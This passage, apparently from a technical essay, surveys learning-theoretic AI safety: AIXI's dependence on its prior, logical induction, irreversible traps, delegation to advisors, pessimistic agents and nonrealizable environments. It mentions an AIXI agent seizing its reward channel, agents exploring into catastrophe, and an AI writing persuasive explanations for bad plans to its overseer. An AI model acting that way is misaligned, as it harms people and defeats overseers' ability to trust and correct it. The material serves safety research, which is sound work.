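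The difference matters when theorists change the programming language that defines the prior. A program in one language needs at most a fixed number of extra bits in another, enough to hold a translator, so the prediction bound rises by at most a constant. AIXI has no comparable guarantee. Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter showed in 2015 that an unlucky choice of universal machine, the formal counterpart of the programming language, can make AIXI behave arbitrarily badly.

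Leike and Hutter proved that some universal machine will make AIXI follow any given computable policy, as long as the policy's expected reward stays above a fixed positive level. Suppose average rewards lie between 0 and 1, and AIXI has a routine that earns 0.3. We can choose a universal machine that puts 80% of the prior weight on programs where everything looks normal while the agent keeps to the routine, but its reward drops to zero forever once it departs. Departing then has an expected value of at most 0.2, so AIXI keeps to the routine. While it does, these programs and the ordinary ones predict the same observations, so the evidence never changes their relative weights.

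They drew the same conclusion about the Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence, which scores a policy $\pi$ as

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu},$$

where $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program for environment $\mu$ and $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the policy's expected total reward there. With a suitable machine, any computable policy scores as close to the maximum as one likes. Hutter had also proved AIXI Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every computable environment and better in one. Leike and Hutter showed that every policy has this property. If two policies ever choose differently, some environment rewards the first choice forever and punishes the second.

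A defender of AIXI can reply that nobody would deliberately choose a language in which many short programs produce hell. That is reasonable, but then the agent's good behaviour comes from a sensible prior, and its optimality theorems don't explain what makes a prior sensible.

### Taylor and Kosoy on where a good prior comes from

Jessica Taylor, who had worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defended using a fixed prior in a 2018 discussion of Kosoy's agenda. Kosoy had described a choice between two buttons, one leading to heaven and one to hell, with no way to check first, and asked what assumption would exclude such cases. Taylor saw no need to exclude them and proposed giving up asymptotic optimality, the requirement that an agent eventually do as well as if it had known its environment. She thought this requirement suited bounded optimization problems but couldn't apply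 to steering a civilization.

Her example was nuclear war. Posterior sampling, a standard learning algorithm, picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probability, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. If the agent gives a 5% probability to the hypothesis that a nuclear war would be good in the long run, it has a 5% chance of starting one each time it draws. If it learns nothing in the meantime, the chance that it has started a war exceeds one half after 14 draws. An agent that maximizes expected utility under its prior would weigh the 5% chance that a war would be good against the 95% chance that it would not, and would not start one.

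Kosoy replied that a suitable agent would discard the pro-war hypothesis before acting on it, because the agent's initial policy, tuned to the more likely hypothesis, would quickly lose value if the pro-war hypothesis were true. She suggested that one might formalize this as a fixed point, but had no theorem. Taylor's example is therefore an objection to posterior sampling, but not to every method that might achieve low regret. Taylor expected learning theory to help researchers choose a prior, but not to produce an algorithm that anyone should trust with large decisions.

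Taylor answered Kosoy's argument from evolution with a hypothetical animal that runs something like AIXI, adapted to a physical body, with an adjustable prior. Evolution tries many simple priors. If one does well in our world, natural selection can find it, and the animal needs no guarantee of doing well in other worlds.

Kosoy held that an account of intelligence had to explain why success in our world is more than a coincidence. People worry about a hostile AI because it would probably defeat them in this universe, rather than on average across universes. She also raised the problem of Bayesian paranoia. Leike and Hutter's construction is an extreme case of this problem and shows that a simple prior can be a terrible one.

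She also suggested that some optimism is part of rationality. Early experimenters with electricity and chemistry couldn't have ruled out destroying the world, but they were right to go ahead. The only serious worries she could recall were about the first atomic bomb and a particle collider, and physicists raised those because they already knew enough to name a specific danger. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because lightning had struck the Earth for billions of years without ending life, which gave the experimenters some grounds for confidence. Also, nobody would be left to record an experiment that had ended the world.

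Taylor accepted part of Kosoy's point. She agreed that the existence of a simple prior that works in our universe needs an explanation, and that Bayesian theory can't explain it for agents with limited computing power. Kosoy said she would expect evolution to find a prior that is a "good lossy compression of actual physics". Such a prior would have a short description and give the true environment a high probability. It would also have to be approximately learnable. Otherwise, giving the true environment a high probability wouldn't lead to good performance.

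Taylor has the better explanation of how an animal could come to have a good prior, but her argument is less reassuring about an AI. Evolution eliminated bad priors because the animals that had them died. Nobody can test a prior this way against mistakes that would kill everyone, so designers need some other reason to trust it. A regret bound would give them a reason if it could cover such mistakes.

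Kosoy's other argument was about computation. Finding the Bayes-optimal policy exactly is intractable even for a few small Markov decision processes, though posterior sampling approaches it in some learnable classes. In 2018 she suspected that tractable approximation was not possible in general. By 2023 she could cite a proof that even approximating the policy is NP-hard for a small number of deterministic hypotheses when the environment may contain traps. An AI that relies only on a good prior may therefore be unable to compute which policy is best under that prior.

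### AIXI-based safety work

AIXI Labs, a new safety organization with Hutter as research director, rejects this argument from computation. Its founders say they would study efficient, provably correct algorithms if any existed for sufficiently general environments, but they consider it too restrictive to demand efficiency in the worst case. AI has always used learned heuristics on problems that are intractable in the worst case, and they think current systems already resemble AIXI more than textbook reinforcement learning. They also criticize the textbook theory for assuming that environments have no traps.

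Cole Wyeth, the lab's founder and executive director, set out the approach in a March 2026 post, *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, and a notice for a symposium on safety applications followed in April. The plan is to analyse risks and safeguards for variants of AIXI, then adapt the most promising safeguards to agents built on language models and test them there. It draws on Michael Cohen's work, which proved safety guarantees for cautious versions of AIXI. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is among the lab's funders.

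All this depends on how closely real systems resemble the ideal one. AIXI Labs believes that agents trained by continual reinforcement learning over long horizons will approach some version of AIXI as they become more powerful, but acknowledges that this claim needs a more rigorous basis. A commenter on its announcement agreed that one can plausibly define a sequence of agents that converges to AIXI, but said this doesn't show that popular training methods produce one. AIXI maximizes reward, whereas developers use reward as a signal of the behaviour they want and change their methods when the signal fails. A proof that AIXI would seize control of its reward channel may therefore not apply to any system that people are building. The lab intends to test the results on real models, which is the right response to this objection. It is also interested in robust learning when the true environment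 is outside the agent's hypotheses, which brings it close to Kosoy's programme.

### Logical induction

Savage's agent and AIXI unrealistically know every logical consequence of what they believe. Asked whether the $10^{100}$th decimal digit of $\pi$ is 7, such an agent would give a probability of 0 or 1, whereas a sensible person who can't do the calculation would say 10%. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant, Taylor and three colleagues published logical induction, an algorithm for assigning probabilities, like that person's 10%, to mathematical claims it has not yet settled.

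"Logical Induction" describes its algorithm as a market. Each day the algorithm sets a price between $0 and $1 for shares in mathematical sentences, and a share pays $1 if its sentence is true. The price acts as the probability that the sentence is true. A separate process proves theorems one after another and publishes them. The traders are computer programs that run in polynomial time, read the past prices and decide what to buy or sell.

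A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay below some fixed amount. A gain or loss is possible if it occurs under some assignment of true and false that is consistent with the theorems published so far. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

Suppose a program generates an endless list of true statements, and the market keeps pricing some of them below 90 cents. A trader could buy one share at such a price, wait for the proof, make at least 10 cents and repeat. It never risks more than 90 cents and its winnings have no limit, so a market that meets the criterion can't keep underpricing the statements this way. The prices of new statements on any such list must approach one dollar, even when the market prices them long before their proofs could be found. If no efficient program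 can detect a pattern in certain remote digits of $\pi$, the price of "this digit is 7" must settle near 10 cents.

To meet the criterion, the algorithm considers a growing list of traders, gives each a limited budget and combines their orders into those of one large trader. It then looks for prices at which the large trader can gain almost nothing. If there is only one sentence to price, the algorithm can raise the price until the trader stops buying. A trader that still buys at one dollar can't profit, because a share never returns more than that. For many sentences, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist, because the traders' orders must change continuously with the prices.

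Logical induction therefore provides a kind of learning guarantee. The algorithm starts ignorant, and the result holds for each efficient trader, not only on average across traders. It resembles a regret bound because a trader's winnings measure how much better the algorithm could have done by detecting that trader's pattern. Taylor, who defended AIXI-like agents in 2018, helped prove the logical induction result. The regret bounds that Appel and Kosoy published in 2025 use an estimator based on a betting market.

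Kosoy's most basic complaint is that the guarantee covers only beliefs. This is a real gap, because good beliefs about mathematics don't solve the problem of exploration. A logical inductor eventually sees every theorem, whatever it believed beforehand, but an agent that never pulls the right-hand lever never learns what reward that lever gives.

Kosoy's complaint about the lack of useful rates is also justified. The proof gives the $k$th trader on the list a weight of about $2^{-k}$ and caps its winnings at roughly $2^k$ dollars. For the hundredth trader, that cap allows more than $10^{31}$ mistakes of ten cents each. Learning from theorems in a fixed order makes this worse, and she calls the likely result "astronomically inefficient".

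Kosoy also objects that logical induction doesn't account for the computation it requires. The traders must be efficient, but the algorithm they can't exploit need not be, and it finds its prices by brute-force search. Kosoy's other objection is that the algorithm doesn't use what it has learned to improve how it learns. It comes to predict its own future prices well, but it always sets them by the same procedure.

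The complaints about rates, computing requirements and self-improvement could apply to a first version of almost any theory. Solomonoff's predictor is still worth studying even though, unlike logical induction, it cannot run on any computer. Only the complaint about goals concerns the theorem's subject, and later work could address it by using logical induction as one part of an agent.

She proposes what she calls a metacognitive agent, which acts in the world and can also run any program it chooses, learning about computations from the outputs. Because it chooses which programs to run, it might learn much faster than a logical inductor. She suggests starting with automata, which are simple machines with a finite number of internal states. Known algorithms can identify an unknown automaton using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with its size, provided they can test it on chosen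 inputs and receive a counterexample whenever they guess wrongly. When an agent has to predict outputs, each wrong prediction provides a counterexample, so the total number of mistakes is also polynomial.

In 2023 this research direction had no theorem yet about a complete agent. It also relies on the approximation that running most programs does no irreversible harm. Under this approximation, the agent can safely make mistakes about computations while it learns, and use the results to plan more carefully in a world where some mistakes are permanent.

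## Whether guarantees survive irreversible mistakes

An agent that runs the wrong program usually loses only time, but one that drives a car off a cliff can't make up for the loss later. A regret bound for agents in the physical world has to account for such irreversible mistakes. Kosoy's two-button example shows that neither more computing power nor a better algorithm solves this problem.

### Two buttons and no way to check

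An agent has $T$ rounds and must press one of two buttons at the start. One button brings a reward of 1 in every round from then on, and the other brings 0 forever. The left button is the good one in world $X$, and the right button is the good one in world $Y$. The buttons look the same, and nothing the agent can observe beforehand depends on which world it is in. All that matters about a policy is the probability $p$ that it presses left, and its regret is

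$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,X,T)=(1-p)\,T,\qquad \mathrm{Reg}(\pi,Y,T)=p\,T.$$

The two regrets add up to $T$, so at least one is $T/2$ or more. Over 10,000 rounds, the lowest worst-case regret is 5,000, which the agent achieves by tossing a coin. More rounds don't help, because the average regret per round stays at one half.

Each world is learnable by itself, but no class that contains both is learnable. A Bayesian agent whose prior gives $X$ a probability of 60% can still maximize its expected reward by pressing left, which earns $0.6T$ on average but nothing in $Y$. Dividing its average regret of $0.4T$ by the 40% probability of $Y$ gives an upper limit of $T$ on its regret in $Y$, which is already the largest regret possible.

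A very short program can simulate either world, so the class of all computable environments contains both and is unlearnable. AIXI's unlimited computing power doesn't help, because computation can't supply the missing information.

Kosoy defines traps in finite MDPs by the long-run reward they forfeit. Let $Q(s,a,\gamma)$ be the highest discounted reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, that an agent can still get after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The safe actions are those that maximize the limit of $Q$ as $\gamma$ approaches 1, and any other action is a trap. Pulling the worse arm of a bandit once is safe by this definition, because the lost reward vanishes in the long-run average. An unavoidable disaster, such as the heat death of the universe if nothing can prevent it, doesn't make any action a trap either, because every alternative also leads to it.

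Learning theorists usually assume that the agent can recover from any mistake. Some require that it can reach every state from every other, and some reset the environment after each episode. These assumptions suit board games, but not spacecraft or surgery, unless the agent learns in a simulation that captures everything that could go wrong.

### Exploring until something breaks

Theorists can also weaken the guarantee by comparing the agent only with what is still possible from its present position. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, the gap between its expected future reward and the best attainable from the same history shrinks to zero. An agent that has pressed the wrong button passes this test, since nothing it could do now would be better. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes an agent called Inq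 that meets this standard if its planning horizon is bounded. Inq explores more often when it expects to learn more.

Meeting even this weaker standard can be dangerous. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that an asymptotically optimal agent eventually causes any given event, such as its own destruction, or loses the opportunity to cause it. The theorem assumes that the true environment offers no way to approach maximal reward forever.

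If the agent eventually stopped trying some course of action in a recurring situation, some computable environment would agree with everything the agent had seen but would grant maximal reward forever after one more try. The agent would pass up that reward again and again, so it wouldn't be asymptotically optimal there. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore keep trying everything. If one of the things it tries has a 1% chance of destroying it each time, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is about 0.7%.

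An agent avoids destroying itself only if the opportunities to do so stop recurring, which Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation. They reason that a capable agent in the real world always has the means to destroy itself. The label is a little harsh, because it would also cover an agent that had permanently removed those opportunities to keep itself safe. The theorem applies to useful events as well as harmful ones, and it gives designers no control over which ones the agent causes.

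AIXI isn't asymptotically optimal, and Cohen and colleagues think it may be right to stop exploring. In their example, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 thereafter, and the agent assigns a 50% probability to that step never coming. With a discount factor of 0.9, testing the second action once at the start has an expected value of about 0.59, against 0.5 for never testing it. After a failed test at step 100, the probability that the second action will ever give a reward is below 1%, and testing it again has a lower expected value than staying with the first. The agent may miss a reward by stopping, but constant testing would be a poor policy if each failed test could kill it.

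### Passwords, and what counts as chance

Kosoy's password game has no traps, but it still rules out a useful regret bound. In a 30-bit version, each action types one bit, and the environment clears a wrong entry only after all 30 bits are typed. The right password earns a reward of 1 on every step from then on. An agent that never repeats a guess needs about 540 million attempts on average, or about 16 billion actions.

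Two quantities that usually measure the difficulty of an environment are both small here. If the rules of the game take 100 bits to describe, the whole environment takes 130. An agent that knew the password could get from any state to any other in at most 59 steps, even if it had to finish a wrong entry first. One might hope for a bound such as

$$\mathrm{Reg}\le K\,D\,\sqrt{T},$$

where $K$ is the description length and $D$ is the travel time. After 10 billion steps this would allow a regret of about 770 million. Systematic search actually has an expected regret of about 8.4 billion, because the agent is probably still guessing. A larger constant could rescue the bound for 30 bits, but not for longer passwords, since each extra bit doubles the search while adding almost nothing to $K$ or $D$.

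Kosoy's repair in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, which treats the password as chance, works by changing what the agent is compared with. Statisticians distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which an agent can reduce by learning, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance. Bayesian regret compares the agent with someone who knows which hypothesis is true, and so has no epistemic uncertainty, but can't foresee chance events within it. If each password is a separate hypothesis, the agent competes with someone who knows the password, and its regret is enormous. If there is only one hypothesis, in which the password is drawn at random before the game starts, the competitor has to search too, so systematic search has zero regret. The agent's behaviour and expected reward are the same in both cases.

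This freedom could make any guarantee empty, because anyone could merge a whole prior into one hypothesis, and the Bayes-optimal policy would then have zero regret by definition. Kosoy therefore needs a principled way to separate structure from chance, and she suggests borrowing one from algorithmic statistics. It describes the environment by a program and an input whose combined length is close to that of the shortest possible description. The length of the shortest such program is the environment's sophistication. In the password game, the program contains the rules and the input contains the password. Kosoy hopes for a regret bound based on this division but has not proved one. She also leaves open how much longer than the shortest description the program and input may be.

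Under the same accounting, the two-button trap can stop counting as a trap. If a fair coin inside a single world determines which button is good, all policies have the same expected reward and none has any regret. Kosoy pointed this out in 2018 and concluded that whether an action is a trap depends on which uncertainty one attributes to the agent and which to the world. The change is reasonable for passwords, because an unlucky guess wastes only a little time, but for traps it hides the loss that a safety guarantee should prevent, since the agent still has an even chance of ending up in the bad state. An agent needs more information to avoid traps, and several researchers have proposed that a person should provide it.

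### Delegating to an advisor

In delegative reinforcement learning, which Kosoy analysed in 2019, the agent can act for itself or hand the current decision to an advisor. If it delegates, it sees the advisor's action and what happens next. In every state, the advisor must never take an action that is a trap, and must take a long-term optimal action with probability greater than some $\varepsilon$. Kosoy calls such an advisor "$\varepsilon$-sane".

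The agent starts with $N$ equally likely hypotheses, each of which describes both the environment and the advisor's behaviour. It uses a form of posterior sampling, the method Taylor criticized, drawing a new hypothesis at the start of each short interval. Before every action, it checks whether any remaining hypothesis implies that the advisor would never take that action in the current state. If so, it delegates to the advisor. The agent updates its beliefs on everything it sees and permanently discards hypotheses whose probability falls below a threshold $\eta$.

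With an advisor, the agent can solve the two-button problem. Its two hypotheses are that the left button is good and the advisor presses it, and that the same is true of the right button. The agent samples one hypothesis, but under the other, the advisor would never press the button recommended by the first, so the agent delegates. The advisor presses the good button, and the agent discards the false hypothesis and learns which button is the trap without pressing it.

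For sufficiently long-lived agents, Kosoy proves that regret under each hypothesis is less than

$$C\left[N^6\,(\ln N)\left(\frac1\varepsilon+|A|\right)(\bar t+1)\right]^{1/4}(1-\gamma)^{1/4}.$$

Here $|A|$ is the number of actions, $\bar t$ measures how much harm a mistake can do when it isn't a trap, and $C$ is an unspecified constant. Regret is again on a scale from 0 to 1. For an agent with an effective lifetime of 100 million steps, $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}=0.01$, and for one that lives 10,000 times as long, it is 0.001. The number of delegations grows only as the fourth root of the lifetime, so delegations become a negligible share of the agent's decisions. This bound can fail, but the probability of failure also shrinks as the lifetime grows.

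The agent can still fall into a trap if it has discarded the true hypothesis. A lower threshold $\eta$ makes this less likely but requires more learning, so Kosoy lowers it as the planned lifetime grows. The agent must know its discount factor in advance to set the threshold and the length of the intervals.

An agent can't meet this bound by delegating forever. In an ordinary bandit every action is safe, so even an advisor who picks arms at random can be $\varepsilon$-sane, and copying that advisor would never bring average regret to zero. Kosoy's agent learns from the advisor which actions are safe and from experience which are best, so it can eventually outperform the advisor by a wide margin.

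The constants make the bound weak even in small problems. With 10 hypotheses, 10 actions, $\varepsilon=0.01$, $\bar t=9$ and an assumed $C=1$, the bound is above 1, and therefore uninformative, until the effective lifetime exceeds about 2.5 billion steps. Reducing it to 0.1 requires a lifetime 10,000 times longer. The theorem also covers only finitely many hypotheses, states and actions. It establishes that traps don't always rule out sublinear regret, but it gives little idea of how much supervision a realistic system would need.

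### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Real agents rarely encounter exactly the same state twice, so they need to apply advice from one situation to another. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied when this is possible. At each step the agent sees an input, such as a patient's scan, and either acts or asks a mentor. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the product of these probabilities is the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe. The agent never observes the probabilities. When it asks, it learns only what the mentor would do.

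An ordinary regret bound would be too weak here, because average loss can shrink to zero even if the agent causes many catastrophes. Plaut and colleagues instead require the total gap between the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe and the agent's to shrink to zero as the planned number of steps grows. The share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor for help must also shrink to zero.

Their main assumption, local generalization, is that advice remains nearly as good in similar situations. If $\mu(x,a)$ is the chance that action $a$ avoids catastrophe on input $x$, and $m(x)$ is the mentor's action, then for some constant $L$

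$$|\mu(x,m(x))-\mu(x,m(x'))|\le L\,\|x-x'\|.$$

This assumption isn't enough by itself. Suppose a million inputs arrive evenly along an interval of length 1, divided into 10,000 equal sections. Each section has its own correct action, and learning one doesn't help the agent predict the others. With $L=1$, a wrong action can carry a catastrophe risk of up to 1 in 20,000, and 1 in 40,000 on average. An agent that asks the mentor only 1,000 times has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, and about half of its guesses are wrong. It therefore takes about 450,000 small risks, and its chance of surviving them all is about 1 in 77,000, although the mentor would have been perfectly safe. Plaut and colleagues prove more generally that if the share of steps on which the agent asks goes to zero, its worst-case chance of catastrophe approaches 1.

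The agent can do better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One sufficient condition is that the class has finite VC dimension and the inputs aren't too concentrated in any small region. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which the class's policies can produce every combination of two actions. The agent keeps a weighted set of candidate policies and normally does what it predicts the mentor would do. It updates the set by asking the mentor at random times, which limits the number of wrong predictions. To limit the harm that each wrong prediction can do, it looks before acting for a similar past input on which the mentor chose the same action, and asks the mentor if it finds none.

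The 2024 paper left open whether an agent could also earn high reward in an MDP with irreversible actions and no resets. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues proved that it can in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025). They compare the agent's rewards with those the mentor would have earned by acting alone from the same starting state. If the mentor would have pressed the good button and the agent presses the bad one, this comparison includes the reward the agent loses in every later round.

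Suppose each state is a point in $n$-dimensional space. The agent asks at random about $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ times, and also whenever the nearest relevant example is farther away than $T^{-1/(n+1)}$. For a policy class of dimension $d$, and leaving out constants and a term for how concentrated the states are, the argument runs

$$\underbrace{d\,T^{\frac{1}{2n+2}}\log T}_{\text{wrong predictions}}\times\underbrace{L\,T^{-\frac{2}{2n+2}}}_{\text{harm from each}}
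= L\,d\,T^{-\frac{1}{2n+2}}\log T.$$

The total chance of making an irreversible mistake therefore shrinks to zero as $T$ grows. Such a mistake can reduce reward by at most about $T$, so the agent's regret is at most about $T$ times that chance, or $L\,d\,T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}\log T$. The number of questions grows with the same power of $T$.

That is sublinear, but only barely when $n$ is large. Ignoring the logarithm, halving the average regret takes about 16 times as many steps in one dimension and about four million times as many in ten. A useful description of a patient or a road has far more than ten dimensions. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that data collected before deployment could help considerably, since the agent would no longer have to ask questions across the whole space.

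The agent also needs a perfect measure of how similar two states are. Standing a metre from a cliff edge is very different from standing a centimetre from it, so a measure based on physical distance may need an enormous $L$. Plaut and colleagues reply that a good encoding would place such states far apart. The agent needn't construct the encoding, but it must compute distances in it. Reliably detecting unfamiliar inputs is an open problem in machine learning.

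Unlike Kosoy's theorem, theirs covers infinitely many states and doesn't require calculating Bayesian beliefs, but it guarantees only that the agent approaches the mentor's performance. Kosoy's agent approaches the best possible performance, even if the advisor rarely acts optimally.

### Pessimism as a safeguard

Both approaches restrict the environment fairly heavily, but *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) assumes only that the true environment belongs to a countable class, which can be nearly as broad as AIXI's. At each step, the agent ranks its world models by probability and keeps the most probable ones, adding models until their combined probability exceeds $\beta$. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected reward over those models. It can also defer to a mentor, and does so more often when a mentor model sampled from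 its beliefs seems likely to earn much more than its own cautious policy.

For any event $E$, such as a particular kind of catastrophe, the safety proof uses a copy $\mu_E$ of the true environment in which reward drops to zero forever once $E$ happens. Until then, the two environments give identical predictions, so any evidence against $\mu_E$ is equally evidence against the true environment. If $\beta$ is high enough, $\mu_E$ remains among the models that the agent considers. Any action that causes $E$ then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses another action or defers. Leike and Hutter used imaginary hells like these to make AIXI keep following a poor routine, and here they keep an agent from doing anything unprecedented.

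The probability that the agent never causes $E$ before the mentor has done so is at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)},$$

where $w(\mu_E)$ is the prior probability of the pessimistic copy. Designers don't have to recognize $E$ or know how to describe it, as long as some model in the class could detect it. This is a remarkable property, because safety rules usually fail on the cases that nobody thought to list.

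However, if $w(\mu_E)$ is $2^{-100}$, a 99% guarantee requires $\beta$ to be within about $10^{-32}$ of 1. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a long time first, so that the agent starts with much more confidence in the true environment. The protection also applies to good events, so an agent this cautious would be as reluctant to cure a disease as to cause a disaster, unless the mentor had done so first.

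The agent can still improve on its mentor in familiar situations. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to decide between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0.5, and the agent provably learns to choose the better action more than half the time. In general, the agent's expected future reward eventually matches or exceeds what the mentor would get from the same position, and the probability that the agent defers to the mentor goes to zero.

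These performance results hold only in the limit, with no rate, so a designer can't use them to predict how many questions the agent will ask or how long it will take to become useful. The calculation is also intractable for any broad class of models. By Kosoy's standard, Cohen and Hutter have a strong safety theorem but no sample complexity bound. They would like finite bounds too, but point out that traps make regret bounds impossible in environments this general. Kosoy gets a regret bound by covering a less general class of environments.

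### Working outward from a safe baseline

An agent may not need an advisor if it already knows some safe actions. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy calls this approach Expanding Safety Envelope. The agent starts with at least one known safe action in every state it can reach by such actions. Trying these actions may reveal more safe ones, which may reveal others in turn. A robot that knows only that the ground floor of a building is safe might find a plan there that shows which staircases will bear its weight. The guarantee would compare the agent with the best policy that uses only actions the agent could have discovered this way.

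This replaces the impossible demand with a more reasonable one. If the robot could never have found out that a staircase was sound, it incurs no regret for staying off it. But the approach doesn't help where no safe baseline exists. In Kosoy's original version of the button example, even doing nothing is unsafe, because the agent goes to hell automatically if it hasn't pressed anything within a minute.

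Another obstacle is that an agent with a broad range of hypotheses can discover safe actions only approximately, because an apparently safe action will almost always be disastrous under some of them. Kosoy expects that guaranteeing optimal behaviour with some risk allowed would be computationally intractable. She suggests a more modest guarantee that would begin only once the agent's beliefs were close to a set of hypotheses with discoverable safe actions. No theorem has been proved for this proposal either.

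In 2018, Kosoy had considered a similar picture for humanity, in which evolution explored the world first, then human societies, then individuals and small groups. Perhaps each was more powerful than the last but inherited enough knowledge to avoid the traps within its reach. Taylor objected that people dealt with ozone-destroying chemicals with scientific and policy knowledge that nobody could have gathered in one lifetime, and that avoiding nuclear war takes continual thought. Kosoy replied that inherited knowledge was part of her picture, and that people had acted on the chemicals only after some damage was visible. Her reply helps her theory but is hardly reassuring, because it suggests that the ozone case did not test whether people can get something right the first time.

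### How much the advisor has to understand

Taylor objected to delegative reinforcement learning by asking why anyone should expect to find a human advisor who avoids every catastrophic action and sometimes takes the best one. Which actions are catastrophic depends on what the AI knows about the world. To judge which ones are, the advisor would need much of the understanding that the AI was supposed to supply.

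Kosoy's bound requires the advisor to take an optimal action only occasionally, which partly relieves the worry about the advisor's ability. If the probability $\varepsilon$ of an optimal action falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million, the regret bound grows about tenfold and the expected burden of delegation about a thousandfold. These increases are large, but the bound still allows the AI to be far more capable than its advisor. However, if the advisor would never take the best action, $\varepsilon$ is zero and there is no bound.

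The safety condition is much stricter. Kosoy's algorithm treats an action as safe if every remaining hypothesis gives the advisor a nonzero chance of taking it. A surgeon who makes a fatal slip once in a million operations violates the condition, and an agent that modelled this surgeon accurately would conclude that the slip was safe. A practical version would need to distinguish rare good ideas from rare disasters, which it can't do just from how often the advisor takes each action.

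Plaut, Zhu and Russell's result weakens more gradually, because it compares the agent's risk with the mentor's. But a mentor with a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe at each step has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe over a million steps, so matching the mentor would not make the agent safe. They suggest that if no nearly safe mentor exists for an application, it may be better not to automate that application.

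An advisor can sometimes avoid a danger without recognizing it. Cohen and colleagues observe that people may avoid some very dangerous sequences of actions simply because the sequences are complicated and unfamiliar. Someone who has never heard of nuclear fission is unlikely to build an unsafe reactor by accident. Taylor's demand for understanding is therefore too strong when the advisor acts alone.

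The protection disappears once the AI has started something the advisor doesn't understand. Taylor's example was an AI that, partway through building a nuclear reactor, asks an advisor who knows nothing about reactors what to do next. Kosoy's theorem covers this case only by assuming that the advisor acts safely in every state, including states the AI has brought about.

Kosoy accepted that this was a real problem. People act on plans and reasons they carry in their heads, and someone who takes over from the AI midway doesn't have the AI's reasons. She proposed that the advisor keep a written diary of its reasoning, which would count as part of the environment. Because the AI acts only as the advisor might, it would have to keep up the diary too. An advisor wouldn't build a reactor without first seeing an explanation of how reactors work, so the AI wouldn't either, and whoever took over would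 find the explanation in the diary. The AI would also need to assume that writing in the diary has no side effects on the rest of the world.

Taylor thought this amounted to requiring transparency, meaning that people can understand the AI's reasoning. Kosoy largely agreed, but considered it an advantage that transparency would follow from the delegation framework instead of needing a separate technique. She is right that the framework gives the AI a reason to write explanations, but it doesn't make them true or comprehensible. A person can write a persuasive argument for a bad plan, so an AI that stays within what a person might write could do the same. An advisor who misreads a correct explanation also can't be counted on to act safely.

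Kosoy had no formal analysis of the diary, and the 2019 theorem doesn't include a diary. Adding one would make the agent's learning problem much harder. The theorem assumes that one of the $N$ hypotheses correctly describes both the environment and the advisor. With a diary, that hypothesis would have to predict how a human responds to any explanation the AI might write.

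## Whether guarantees survive a world the agent cannot model

A human advisor is one of many things that an agent can't describe exactly. Outside games and simulations, the agent is unlikely to have any hypothesis that correctly describes everything affecting its rewards. This setting is called nonrealizable, and Brittany Gelb argues in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025) that it is relevant to various situations that matter for alignment.

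### Why the true world doesn't fit

An agent that learns by comparing hypotheses has to compute what each one predicts, so every hypothesis must take less computation than the agent does. The physical world contains the agent, so an exact description of it takes at least as much computation as the agent. As Kosoy put it to Filan, the agent is too big to fit into its own hypothesis space. Sealing the agent off from the world wouldn't help much, because the world would still contain people, companies and other AI systems as complex as the agent.

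For any program that computes a probability for the next bit of a sequence, there is a sequence on which an agent using the program to guess is wrong every time. Suppose the agent guesses whichever bit the program considers likelier, and guesses 1 in a tie. The sequence has a 1 wherever the program gives 1 a probability below one half, and a 0 everywhere else. Over 10,000 bits the agent gets none right, while someone tossing a coin gets about 5,000. Anyone who can run the program can produce this sequence with one extra comparison per bit, much as a rival trader might bet against an investment program after working out its strategy. Solomonoff's predictor can handle every computable sequence only because it is uncomputable.

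The classical guarantees don't cover environments the agent cannot model, because a Bayesian agent's regret has no useful bound when its prior gives the true environment zero probability. An agent might still do well when its hypotheses are nearly right, but it can also ignore an obvious pattern.

Kosoy's example for Filan was an endless sequence in which every even-numbered bit is 0 and the odd-numbered bits follow no rule that the agent could compute. Suppose the odd bits happen to have been 1 so far, and the agent has two equally likely hypotheses. On the first, even bits are 0 with probability 0.9 and odd bits are fair coin tosses. On the second, even bits are fair coin tosses and odd bits are 1 with probability 0.99. Each pair of bits multiplies the odds in favour of the second hypothesis by

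$$\frac{0.5\times0.99}{0.9\times0.5}=1.1.$$

After 100 pairs, the agent favours the second hypothesis by nearly 14,000 to 1 and treats the even bits as random, although every one has been 0. More data makes it more confident in this mistake. If it can pay 0.6 for a ticket that returns 1 when the next even bit is 0, it stops buying after 12 pairs and gives up about 395 units of certain profit over 1,000 pairs.

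A designer could fix this case by adding a hypothesis that combines both patterns. But the odd bits stand for everything in the world too complex for the agent to compute, and a Bayesian hypothesis must assign probabilities to all of it. Averaging over many hypotheses doesn't avoid this, because the average is still a single distribution with definite predictions about the odd bits. Kosoy describes the Bayesian agent's mistaken certainty that the world is computationally simple as a dogma.

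Some theorems cover Bayesian agents with a false model, but they assume an ergodic environment, which roughly means one that settles into a stable statistical pattern. Kosoy objects that the physical world will settle into such a pattern only at its heat death, after everything interesting has happened.

### Other ways to relax the assumption

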